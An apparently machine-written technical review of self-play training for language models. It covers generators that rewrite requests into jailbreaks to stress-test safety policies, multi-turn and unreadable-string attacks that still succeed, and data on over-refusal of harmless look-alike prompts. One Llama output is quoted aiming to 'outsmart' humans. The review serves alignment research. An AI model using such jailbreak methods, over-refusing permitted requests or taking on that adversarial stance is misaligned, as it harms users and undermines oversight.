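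2. As policy, the model responds to the rewritten request. In both roles it reasons before answering, and neither role sees the other's reasoning.
3. A 7-billion-parameter judge, WildGuard, labels the prompt as harmful or harmless, labels the response the same way, and records whether the response is a refusal.
4. The policy earns reward for a harmless response and for refusing only when the prompt is harmful. The generator earns the opposite, plus a bonus for preserving the request's intent.
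5. One update adjusts the shared weights, after normalizing the rewards separately for each role.

The policy also trains on an equal number of requests that the generator hasn't rewritten. If each part of its reward is worth 1 point, the totals are as follows:

| Prompt | Response | Harm | Refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer, not a refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
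| Harmful | Unsafe answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Safe answer | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless | Unsafe answer | −1 | +1 | 0 |

When half the prompts are harmful, a policy that refuses everything averages 1 point, while one that judges every prompt correctly averages 2. Including harmless requests therefore rewards the policy for distinguishing them from harmful ones.

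### What the equilibrium guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that if the players reach a Nash equilibrium, the policy gives a response that the judge rates as safe to every possible prompt. The proof assumes a simpler reward than the one in the table. The judge gives −1 to an unsafe response, zero to a bare refusal, and zero or more to any other safe response.

Suppose that, at equilibrium, the policy responds unsafely to some prompt. The generator could send that prompt every time, so the policy's average reward could be no higher than −1. But the policy could get 0 by refusing everything. It would gain by switching, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

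Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium. It also doesn't rule out harmful responses that the judge mistakes for safe ones. A policy that refuses everything satisfies the theorem, and in the simplified game it is part of an equilibrium if there is one request for which no response beats a refusal. The generator can keep sending that request, and neither side can do better.

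The reward used in practice weakens the argument further. With equal weights, an unsafe answer to a prompt the judge considers harmless scores 0, the same as a refusal, so the proof no longer rules out that answer.

### Self-play compared with fixed opponents

Updating both roles through self-play kept the generated prompts varied. They were 17.8% more diverse, measured by similarity in meaning, than prompts from a generator trained against a fixed policy. GPT-4o sorted about 250 prompts from each generator into 35 known strategies. One strategy accounted for 86.3% of the prompts from the generator facing a fixed policy, while no strategy exceeded 30% under self-play. Wallace and colleagues saw the same pattern in human writers. Self-play seems to preserve variety more than increase it, since its prompts were only 4.1% more diverse than those the model wrote before training.

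Liu and colleagues evaluated safety on 14 benchmarks. Nine are fixed sets of harmful prompts, two are fixed sets of harmless ones, and three are automated attackers that adapt to the model. On the nine harmful sets, the average relative improvement was between 33% and 45% for four standard models. The paper's headline figure of up to 95% matches a fall from 6.3% to 0.3% for one model on plain harmful requests, which it already handled well.

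The next table compares self-play on Qwen2.5-14B with reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts for the same model. The "+ own answers" columns show results with added supervised training on answers the model gave to harmless prompts before safety training. This addition is meant to preserve the model's general ability. The first four rows give the percentage of unsafe responses.

| Test | Before | Fixed prompts | Self-play | Fixed prompts + own answers | Self-play + own answers |
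|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest jailbreaks | 16.9 | 9.4 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| WildJailbreak | 74.2 | 51.4 | 27.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| DAN jailbreaks | 21.7 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| HarmBench jailbreaks | 13.1 | 8.3 | 4.6 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Harmless look-alikes answered | 99.2 | 98.3 | 95.5 | 98.8 | 96.9 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 36.9 | 22.5 | 21.0 | 35.5 | 38.1 |

Self-play clearly produced the safer model when neither method included the supervised training. When both did, its advantage was largest on WildJailbreak, the dataset that also supplied the training requests, and disappeared on DAN.

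This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adapting to the policy, because the fixed set appears to have contained only the original requests and no rewrites, and self-play used 50% more training examples. A fairer control would rewrite the same requests with a generator that never learns which rewrites succeed.

### AdvGame: separate models with different goals

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) ran that control as part of a different design. Its method, AdvGame, uses separate models for the two roles because a model that will write harmful prompts on request is unsafe to deploy.

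AdvGame's generator is trained to make the policy mistake harmful requests for harmless ones, or the reverse. It does better when the policy answers a harmful request, or deflects a harmless one by offering only related safe information. It does not gain every time the policy loses, because it could then succeed by provoking gibberish, which is neither a safe response to a harmful request nor a useful answer to a harmless one.

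For each original request, the generator writes two versions and the policy responds twice to each. A judge discards versions that have changed the request's intent, then compares the rest in pairs instead of scoring them individually. The policy trains to prefer the better response to each version, and the generator trains to prefer the more successful version, both with DPO or a similar loss. The prompts and responses come from moving averages of the two models' recent weights, which keeps training stable.

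The table gives Paulus and colleagues' own measurements, in percentages, with GPT-4o as the safety judge. The first three columns show unsafe responses.

| Model | HarmBench jailbreaks | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless look-alikes answered | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 100.0 | 55.5 |
| with Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| with AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 94.4 | 61.3 |
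| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0 | 58.6 | 49.3 | 98.8 | 33.6 |
| with Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 11.5 | 32.3 | 72.8 | 13.6 |
| with AdvGame | 7.4 | 6.4 | 42.0 | 69.9 | 41.0 |

AdvGame did best on most of these tests, but it had far more resources. Its runs could use 16 processors for up to 48 hours, while Self-RedTeam's used four of the same processors for two to four hours. AdvGame's judges were also much larger, with 32 or 70 billion parameters. The new measurements, made with a different judge, confirm most of Self-RedTeam's safety gains, but not the fall from 39.0% to 22.2% on DAN that Liu and colleagues had reported for the Qwen model.

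Removing parts of AdvGame shows that little of its gain depended on targeting. In the control run, the generator learned to write prompts in the right format but not to make them succeed.

| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench jailbreaks | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Generator not trained to succeed | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores responses one at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
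| No moving average | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The untargeted generator produced 82% to 99% of the full improvement, depending on the test. Untargeted prompts also came close to the full improvement in ReverseGen's safety experiment. Training the generator still cut unsafe responses on WildJailbreak from 16.6% to 8.5%, but the choice of judge and the stability of training mattered much more.

### Over-refusal, lost ability and unfamiliar attacks

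A policy over-refuses when it turns down harmless requests, usually because they resemble harmful ones. After AdvGame training, the Llama model answered 69.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless look-alikes, down from 98.8%. How serious this is depends on how common such requests are. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 prompts are harmful jailbreaks and 1,000 are harmless look-alikes. At the measured rates, AdvGame would prevent about 52 unsafe responses and cause about 289 needless refusals. That might be worthwhile if the harmful requests are dangerous enough, but a developer who tests only on harmful prompts would not detect the added refusals.

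Measurements of this drop vary. Liu and colleagues found that Self-RedTeam lowered the same Llama model's rate only from 98.4% to 93.6%, but Paulus and colleagues measured 72.8% after training their own copy with the published code.

They also found a larger loss of general ability. In their tests, Self-RedTeam cut Llama's AlpacaEval win rate from 29.9% to 13.1%, whereas Liu and colleagues reported a drop from 24.7% to 21.4%. Liu and colleagues also measured a fall from 77.3% to 69.3% on IFEval.

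The required reasoning format, rather than the adversarial prompts, probably caused most of that loss. In the Qwen2.5-14B experiment, training on fixed prompts lowered the AlpacaEval score almost as much as self-play did, while self-play without the private reasoning kept the score at 37.7%. AdvGame, whose policy answers in its usual format, largely preserved general ability in both models.

Neither method protects well against attacks unlike those its generator writes:

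- Long conversations: Self-RedTeam trains on single prompts. An automated attacker that spreads a harmful request over several turns succeeded on 44 of 50 requests against Qwen2.5-7B before training and still succeeded on 40 afterwards.
- Unreadable text: AdvGame's generator writes ordinary language. Adaptive attacks in ordinary language succeeded 7% to 13% of the time against the trained models, but attacks containing unreadable strings succeeded about 25% of the time.
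- Jailbreaks collected from users: AdvGame reduced Llama's unsafe responses on DAN only from 49.3% to 42.0%. Three other defences, tested on a closely related Llama model, had rates of 1% or less.

Those three defences had a worse problem with over-refusal. They answered between 11.2% and 68.0% of the harmless look-alikes, compared with AdvGame's 69.9%.

### Do harmless look-alikes prevent over-refusal?

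The usual response to over-refusal is to train on harmless prompts that look harmful. For example, "How do I shoot a wedding in poor light?" contains the word "shoot" but is a question about photography. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame both include such prompts and use generators to try to make them more misleading.

Self-RedTeam's three Qwen models still answered about 97% or 98% of WildJailbreak's harmless look-alikes after training. When Liu and colleagues tested an alternative called latent adversarial training, the share of harmless prompts that the Llama model answered in XSTest, another benchmark, fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. The two methods differ in many other ways, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the look-alikes.

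Paulus and colleagues think Llama over-refused because its generator was too weak to write difficult harmless prompts. In their tests, both training methods caused far more over-refusal with Llama than with Qwen, which fits this explanation. How a harmless prompt resembles a harmful one also seems to matter. After AdvGame training, Llama answered slightly more of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words, but far fewer of those in WildJailbreak, which are structured like jailbreaks. Paulus and colleagues suggest adding varied harmless prompts with that structure, but didn't try it.

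Training on harmless prompts that look harmful isn't enough by itself to keep a model from refusing harmless requests. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama by self-play without private reasoning, it answered only 52.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, even though half of its training requests were harmless. When they trained it with private reasoning, it answered 85.2%.

Neither study trained the same model with and without harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Self-RedTeam's supervised training comes closest to this test, because half of its 30,000 examples were answers to such requests. The table shows percentages on WildJailbreak without and with this training.

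| Model trained by self-play | Unsafe responses to harmful prompts | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 51.0 → 53.9 | 94.8 → 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.8 → 48.9 | 94.0 → 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.2 → 37.2 | 95.5 → 96.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.0 → 21.4 | 85.2 → 93.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with its original safety training removed | 53.6 → 24.0 | 91.8 → 80.6 |

After the supervised training, four of the five models answered more harmless prompts but also gave more unsafe responses. The fifth became safer but refused more harmless prompts. The extra examples seem to have changed how readily the models refused, but there is little sign that the models got better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

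## Training experiments: problems at the edge of what the policy can solve

Rewarding a generator whenever the policy fails can work in safety training, but in mathematics it would produce impossible problems. Several groups therefore reward the generator for problems that the policy solves only some of the time. Most of these problems are in mathematics and code, and the policy trains on correctness rather than human preferences, so gains on them don't show that people would like the model's emails or advice any better. But the studies show how a generator responds to a reward for moderate difficulty, and Chu and colleagues already apply a similar idea to open-ended requests by keeping those on which a judge's scores vary most. Researchers can also measure how often a model's own labels are wrong in these studies, which is much harder to do for preferences.

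The idea is older than language models. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) trained two agents called Alice and Bob. Alice performs a task in a simulated world, and Bob has to repeat or reverse it. Alice's reward grows with the extra time Bob needs, which favours tasks that are easy for Alice and hard for Bob. Because Alice has just done the task, it is probably possible. *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa and colleagues, 2017) trained a neural network to propose goals of intermediate difficulty, where the learner's chance of success lies between a chosen minimum and maximum.

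### Absolute Zero: running code to get the answers

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used one language model as both generator and policy. They gave it no training problems, only a single example program that returns its input unchanged. Each task combines a program, an input and an output, and the policy has to work out one of the three from the others. Suppose the program returns the second-largest number in a list:

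- Deduction: the policy sees the program and the input [4, 9, 2], and predicts the output, 4.
- Abduction: it sees the program and the output 4, and finds an input that produces it. Both [4, 9, 2] and [4, 7] are correct.
- Induction: it sees some inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. Hidden examples test the result.

For deduction and abduction, training works as follows:

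1. The model sees some of its earlier tasks and writes a new program and input that differ from them.
2. Python runs the program to get the output. The system rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages, or give different outputs when run twice.
3. The policy attempts the task, and Python checks its answers.
4. The generator earns 1 minus the pass rate, or nothing if every attempt fails. The policy earns 1 for each correct answer. Both rewards update the same weights.

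Running the program gives the right output even if the policy can't work it out, so labels stay accurate as tasks get harder. However, this limits the tasks to questions about short programs that give the same result every time they run.

Zhao and colleagues tested their models on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. The average score, which gives the two subjects equal weight, rose from 39.8 to 46.8 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 40.2 to 50.4 for its code-specialized version. Mathematics scores rose more than coding scores, by 10.9 and 15.2 points respectively for the two models, even though all the training tasks were about code.

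The paper emphasizes that the second model scored 1.8 points higher than the best earlier model, which had trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems. But that earlier model started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. From the same starting point, Absolute Zero scored 1.8 points lower than the earlier model. It scored about the same as a model trained on 8,500 curated problems, which scored 46.3, and that is still impressive for a method that needs no problem set.

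Larger models gained more. The code models improved by 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. On tasks like those used in training, the smallest model levelled off, while the other two were still improving after 200 steps. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points. In one answer, it wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans." Python checks only the final answer, so the reward does not discourage reasoning like this.

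### R-Zero: taking a vote on the answers

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, wanted to generate mathematics problems in ordinary language, which Python can't solve just by running them. They used the policy's most common answer as the answer key. The generator and the policy start as two copies of the same model and train in turn. Each round has four steps:

1. The generator trains for five steps. The policy answers each new question ten times, and the generator earns most when half the answers match the most common one. It loses reward for questions that resemble others in the batch.
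2. The generator writes 8,000 questions.
3. The policy answers each question ten times. The most common answer becomes the key, and the question stays only if between three and seven answers match it.
4. The policy trains for 15 steps on the remaining questions, earning 1 for an answer that matches the key and 0 otherwise.

The next table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks. The scores for the first three rounds come from the *R-Zero* project page, and those for the fourth come from an appendix to the paper. The "untrained generator" column gives the policy's scores after training on questions from a generator that had not been through step 1.

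| Model | Before | Untrained generator | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 44.4 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.2 | 51.9 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.7 | not given |

More than three-quarters of each model's gain came in the first round. The 4-billion-parameter model got worse in the fourth round, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model got worse after the first. The small differences between later rounds deserve little weight, since the paper gives the 4B model's final score as 49.07 in one table and 49.93 in another. This early peak may not be typical of self-generated training. *MM-Zero* (2026) reports that its method, which also generates images, was still improving after five rounds, when average accuracy was 56.6%.

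Training on generated questions worked almost as well as training on a labelled set of mathematics problems. For the 4B model, the seven benchmark scores that Huang, Yu and colleagues report average 49.9 after R-Zero, 50.6 after training on the labelled set, and 51.0 after training on a mixture. Running R-Zero first and then training on the labelled set worked best, scoring 2.35 points higher than training on the labelled set alone.

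Using separate models for the two roles also worked better than using one. When one model did both, its score peaked at 47.3 after the first round, and its answer keys were less accurate in every round than those produced with separate models. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but its labels come from Python, so the model's overconfidence can't corrupt them.

### Why votes become less reliable on harder problems

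When a question has two plausible answers, a majority vote is more accurate than a single answer only if the policy is right more than half the time. Suppose the policy answers such a question nine times independently. If each answer has an 80% chance of being right, the majority is right 98% of the time. At 60% the majority is right 73% of the time, and at 40% only 27%. As problems get harder, the policy's accuracy falls below 50% on more of them. When wrong answers are scattered, the right one can still win with less than half the votes, but models often make the same mistake repeatedly, and that mistake then wins the vote.

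Suppose the policy is asked how a shop's final price compares with the original after a 20% increase followed by a 20% cut. The right answer is 4% lower, but the policy says "the same" six times out of ten and "4% lower" the other four. R-Zero's key becomes the majority answer, "the same." The generator receives a reward of 0.8 out of a possible 1, before the repetition penalty, and the question passes the filter. Training then makes the wrong answer more common. With a correct key, the pass rate would be 0.4 and the reward for moderate difficulty would still be 0.8, but training would make the right answer more common.

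Huang, Yu and colleagues checked the answer keys for the 4B model against GPT-4o's answers and, separately, against Gemini's. The table shows the percentage of keys that each check counted as correct.

| Check | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 200 questions per round | 79.0 | 69.0 | 63.0 | not given |
| Gemini | 71.0 | 56.2 | 48.8 | 42.2 |

The questions were also getting harder. The policy from the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly, but only 47% of the third round's. GPT-4o and Gemini will have made some mistakes too, which may help explain why the two checks differ by up to 14 points, but both show a steep fall.

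The 4B model's mathematics score was highest after the third round, when more than half its answer keys may have been wrong, whereas the 0.6B model started to decline when about 71% of its keys were right. Huang, Yu and colleagues conclude that wrong keys can't be the only cause of the decline, and suggest that training only on self-generated data also reduces variety or amplifies a model's biases.

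R-Zero's reward makes the labelling problem worse because it steers the generator towards questions on which the policy's answers disagree. Questions with unanimous answers would usually have more trustworthy labels, but the generator gets no reward for them. The paper calls the share of matching answers "empirical accuracy," which is misleading because the answers aren't checked against a correct one. *Learning What to Practice* (2026), which reuses the reward, calls it self-consistency. The theoretical argument for the 50% target has the same limitation. It relies on a lower bound of p(1 − p)/(2β²) on the policy's distance from an optimal policy, which is highest at p = 0.5. When the answer key comes from a majority vote, the "optimal" policy is one trained to agree with the majority, even when the majority is wrong.

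*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions on which several versions of the policy disagree. It still sets the answer key by a vote, now over the versions' pooled answers. Disagreement between versions may reveal harder questions than disagreement within one version, but it is also a sign that the answer key may be wrong.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that feedback becomes more vulnerable to shared errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence. A vote among one model's answers provides almost no independent evidence. For open-ended requests, the nearest equivalent is a policy that judges its own responses. The declining accuracy of R-Zero's labels is a reason to expect those judgements to get worse as a generator makes the requests harder.

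### All-or-nothing rewards and answers from documents

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) also used majority votes for arithmetic and algebra, but with a simpler reward for the generator. The generator gets 1 if some but not all of the policy's answers agree, and 0 if they are all the same or all different. The only input is a prompt naming a topic, such as algebra word problems.

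Accuracy rose from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations. Learning to present answers correctly accounted for a small part of the gain in multiplication and most of the gain in linear equations, since a policy rewarded only for format reached 82.6% and 55.3%. Chen and colleagues report the best test result from 100 training steps, averaged over three runs, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

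One of their published samples shows how a shared mistake could become a label. The generator produced the problem 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which equals about 235.69. The policy truncated 3.69 to 3 and answered 235. If most of its other answers contained the same error, training would have reinforced it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't correct such errors without outside help.

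For programming problems, the generator writes five tests along with each problem, and gets a reward of 1 if the policy's solution passes some of them but not all. Accuracy on Codeforces, a set of competition problems, rose from 32.0% to 39.1%. But this reward can favour broken tests. If one of the five tests is wrong, a correct solution passes only the other four and the generator gets the full reward, whereas it would get nothing if all five were right.

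*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) takes the answers from documents instead. One model acts as both generator and policy. The generator reads a passage and writes a question with an answer from the text, and the policy then answers the question eight times without seeing the passage. The generator has information that the policy lacks, as POP's judge does for open-ended questions. Given a passage about the solar system, an early version of the generator wrote a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. Given the same passage, a later version wrote a question about how far an alien planet must be from its star for a moon of a given size and distance to cause perfect eclipses.

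The documents help keep the answers factual, and removing them lowered the 4B model's average score from 43.9 to 40.7. The generator can still misread a document or write a question with several correct answers.

### What the rewards favour

The table gives each reward at five values of p, before any penalty for repetition or bad formatting. In Absolute Zero and SPICE, p is the share of the policy's answers that match a reference answer, which comes from Python in Absolute Zero and from the document in SPICE. In R-Zero and Self-Questioning Language Models, p is the share that match the most common answer. For code problems, Self-Questioning Language Models instead uses the share of tests passed.

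| Method | Generator's reward | p = 0 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 1 − p, but 0 if p = 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| R-Zero | 1 − 2 × (distance between p and 0.5) | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Self-Questioning Language Models | 1 if p is between 0 and 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SPICE | exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² / 0.02) | 0.04 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

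Of the four rewards, only Absolute Zero's is higher at a solve rate of 0.25 than at 0.5. It uses the same formula that Faro and colleagues used to select puzzles, and it is highest for problems that the policy solves once in many attempts. R-Zero's and SPICE's rewards both peak at 0.5, but SPICE's, which is based on the variance p(1 − p), falls more slowly on either side. The all-or-nothing reward is the same for a problem that the policy nearly always solves as for one it rarely solves.

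In a vote, p can't be zero, because the most common answer always matches itself. If all ten of R-Zero's answers differ, p is 0.1 and the reward is 0.2. Chen and colleagues sampled only four answers, so p = 0.25 means that all four differ. In that case they set the reward to 0 instead of the 1 shown in the table.

Guessing can also make an impossible question look moderately difficult. SPICE writes some multiple-choice questions with four options. If the passage doesn't determine the answer and the policy guesses at random, p averages 0.25. Over eight attempts, the generator's reward then averages about 0.68, compared with about 0.04 for an impossible question without options. SPICE's average score was higher when it used both kinds of question (44.9) than with multiple choice alone (42.0).

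Liu, Jin and colleagues ran three of the methods with the same test procedure. Their table also includes a policy trained on questions from a fixed generator with 32 billion parameters. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning.

| Model | Before | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Fixed 32B generator | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
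| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE had the highest average with every model. However, its score for OctoThinker-8B exactly matches the best competing score on 7 of the 11 benchmarks. This is very unlikely to be chance, so the published table may contain errors, and the size of SPICE's lead is uncertain. R-Zero and Absolute Zero scored about the same here, although Huang, Yu and colleagues had found R-Zero ahead in mathematics by 3.5 points with the 4B model and 1.0 with the 8B model.

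The methods also differ in their data and sources of answers, so this comparison can't show which reward formula is best. When Liu, Jin and colleagues changed only the formula within SPICE, the average ranged from 40.7 to 44.9.

### Training the generator or leaving it alone

Three of these studies also trained a policy on problems from a generator that had not been trained to generate problems. The R-Zero rows use the scores after one round, as in the paper's own comparison.

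| Experiment | Before | Untrained generator | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 42.6 | 44.4 | 48.1 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 49.2 | 51.9 | 53.4 |
| Self-Questioning, multiplication | 79.1 | 93.4 | 94.8 |
| Self-Questioning, linear equations | 44.0 | 56.3 | 60.0 |
| Self-Questioning, Codeforces | 32.0 | 34.3 | 39.1 |

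Training the generator helped in every row, but by very different amounts. The untrained generator produced 80% of the trained generator's gain in Absolute Zero and 91% in multiplication, but only about a third in R-Zero's smaller model and on Codeforces. In multiplication, the difference between the two generators is within the variation between runs.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that training one model for both jobs causes some interference, which might explain why training their generator added only 1.4 points. Showing the generator its earlier tasks and asking for something different mattered more, since performance fell by 3.0 points without it. Zheng and colleagues similarly found that in safety training, a reward for variety helped more than adapting to the policy.

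In SPICE, the generator clearly adapted. When Liu, Jin and colleagues tested a policy saved at step 200 on questions from later generators, its pass rate fell from 55% to 35%. When they tested later policies on questions from the step-200 generator, the pass rate rose from 55% to 85%. The policy improved more slowly when the generator wasn't trained.

### LURE: choosing a difficulty and letting a program write the task

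In *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (Yu, Chen and Tan, 2026), the generator only sets the difficulty of a task instead of writing the whole problem. A program then builds the task, and another program checks the policy's work. This method, LURE, has three kinds of task: questions that require combining several facts, instructions with several constraints, and logic-grid puzzles. In a puzzle, for example, the generator can change the size of the grid.

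The generator's reward is min(p, 1 − p), minus a penalty for repeating the same settings. At the five pass rates used above, min(p, 1 − p) is 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.10 and 0. That term is half of R-Zero's reward, but here p is a real pass rate because a program has checked the answers. The policy also earns credit for partial progress, so it can learn from a puzzle it never completes.

Yu and colleagues trained three models for eight rounds, each on all three kinds of task. Each table cell gives the percentage scores before training, after R-Zero and after LURE.

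| Model | PhantomWiki (combining facts) | IFEval (instructions) | ZebraLogic (puzzles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.0 / 50.8 / 65.8 | 63.0 / 57.9 / 61.2 | 11.6 / 14.2 / 16.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 / 3.3 / 4.2 | 37.5 / 42.5 / 44.5 | 12.8 / 14.6 / 15.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.7 / 34.2 / 40.0 | 60.4 / 62.5 / 66.2 | 13.1 / 15.1 / 18.2 |

LURE beat R-Zero in all nine comparisons, although it left Qwen slightly worse at following instructions than before training. It is unclear how much of the lead came from the choice of difficulty, because LURE also used checked answers, credit for partial progress, and a policy split into a planner and an executor.

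With this approach, the generator can't write an ambiguous question or exploit a faulty vote. It also can't find a weakness that the developer's programs don't cover. If the policy fails every puzzle about train timetables, but the programs never generate one, changing the difficulty won't reveal the problem.

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) uses optimization software to ground the training. Its model, OPT-Zero, averaged 81.6% on six sets of optimization problems, compared with 69.1% when only the generator trained. A simpler all-or-nothing reward for the policy gave 68.0%, so the policy's reward also mattered a lot here.

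### SPADE: writing the environment and a hint

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the generator much more freedom. The generator writes a complete environment in Python, with starting conditions, rules for what each action does, and code that calculates the reward. An environment could be a word-guessing game that gives feedback after every guess, or a task that requires the policy to use several software tools in order. The generator's input includes documents from a large collection and a record of its earlier environments, which help it find new subjects.

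The generator also writes a hint for each environment. The policy tries the task with and without the hint, and the generator's reward is the difference between the two results. This difference estimates regret, using the policy with the hint in place of the best possible policy. PAIRED used a second learner for that role. The invented examples below compare this reward with R-Zero's formula applied to the pass rate without the hint.

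| Task | Pass rate without hint | Pass rate with hint | SPADE's reward | R-Zero's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A game the policy has mastered | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A hard puzzle with a useful hint | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| An impossible puzzle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guessing a coin toss, with a useless hint | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Guessing a random password that the hint reveals | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

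With the hint, a developer can reward hard tasks that the policy almost never solves by itself and avoid rewarding a coin toss, which would score highest under a reward based on pass rate. But the last task earns the highest reward even though the policy learns nothing from it. G-Zero had a similar weakness, since its most highly rewarded hints often seemed to reveal the answer. A developer using this reward therefore has to check that hints help the policy work out a solution rather than supply it.

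SPADE's largest model has 30 billion parameters, about twice as many as Absolute Zero's largest. On eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, code and reasoning, it averaged 5.3 points more than the best model trained on a fixed set of environments. The fixed sets included RLVE, a collection of 400 hand-built environments whose difficulty adjusts to the policy, so adjustable difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the lead. In separate tool-use experiments, SPADE raised the same model's scores by 5.7 points on one benchmark and 13.9 on another.

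Letting the model write the environment also brings back a labelling problem that Absolute Zero avoided. If a task asks for a program's output, whatever Python returns is correct by definition. A SPADE environment has a description that the policy reads and code that checks whether the policy succeeded, and the two can disagree. The description might specify the cheapest flight while the code rewards the shortest one. Checking that the code runs won't catch this mistake, and a hint that gives away the code's real rule would make the faulty environment look excellent for training.

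## Controlled comparisons: how much of the gain comes from targeting

Most studies of targeted generation compare a model trained with the complete method to the same model before training. The measured gain therefore includes the effect of everything the method changed, not only the targeting. Suppose a model scores 40 before training and 51 after training on targeted prompts. If the same amount of training on its old prompts would have brought it to 44, and on untargeted prompts from the same generator to 49, then targeting added only 2 of the 11 points.

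### Rival explanations and the baselines that test them

| Possible cause of a gain | Baseline that tests it |
|---|---|
| More training | Train on the old prompts with equal compute |
| More prompts | Add equally many untargeted generated prompts, or new human prompts |
| A stronger model's help | Have the same model write and answer untargeted prompts |
| Topics closer to the benchmark | Give the untargeted prompts the same mix of topics |
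| Selection alone | Choose existing prompts by the same measurement and write none |

Untargeted generation is the most useful of these baselines because it can rule out several causes at once if it uses the same writer, source of answers and number of prompts as targeted generation. If a data gate then filters both sets of prompts by the policy's pass rate, the untargeted set also depends on the policy, so the comparison measures only the targeting done during writing.

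In SwS, a model much larger than any of the policies wrote the new problems, and Liang and colleagues found that only about 35% of these problems fell within the range of pass rates used for training. The policies could therefore have gained from the larger model's writing and from filtering by pass rate, even if choosing weak topics contributed nothing.

The topic explanation applies to *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), which trains a model on open-ended tasks scored with rubrics. After each step, the system compares its generated tasks with statistics from a benchmark, including the mix of use cases, and revises the generator's instructions. This is a sensible way to limit prompt drift, but it also steers training toward the benchmark's topics, so a fair baseline would need to use the same statistics.

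### Equal numbers of generated prompts

*Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* has one of the cleanest tests of targeting, using four mathematics and logic datasets, each with a different small student model. In each round, a selection rule picked 1,000 examples, and a stronger model wrote and answered a new problem based on each one. The student then trained from scratch on everything generated so far. Picking examples at random, the untargeted version, took 33% to 100% more generated problems to match the best selection rule. That range somewhat overstates the benefit of targeting, because the best rule varied between datasets and a developer wouldn't know in advance which one to use.

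On one dataset, Game of 24, where the student has to make 24 from four given numbers, picking the examples with the lowest reward-model scores worked worse than picking at random, even though it led to problems that were harder for the student. The paper attributes this to the reward model's bias toward long answers. All these experiments trained the student to imitate the stronger model's answers, so the results may not carry over to preference training.

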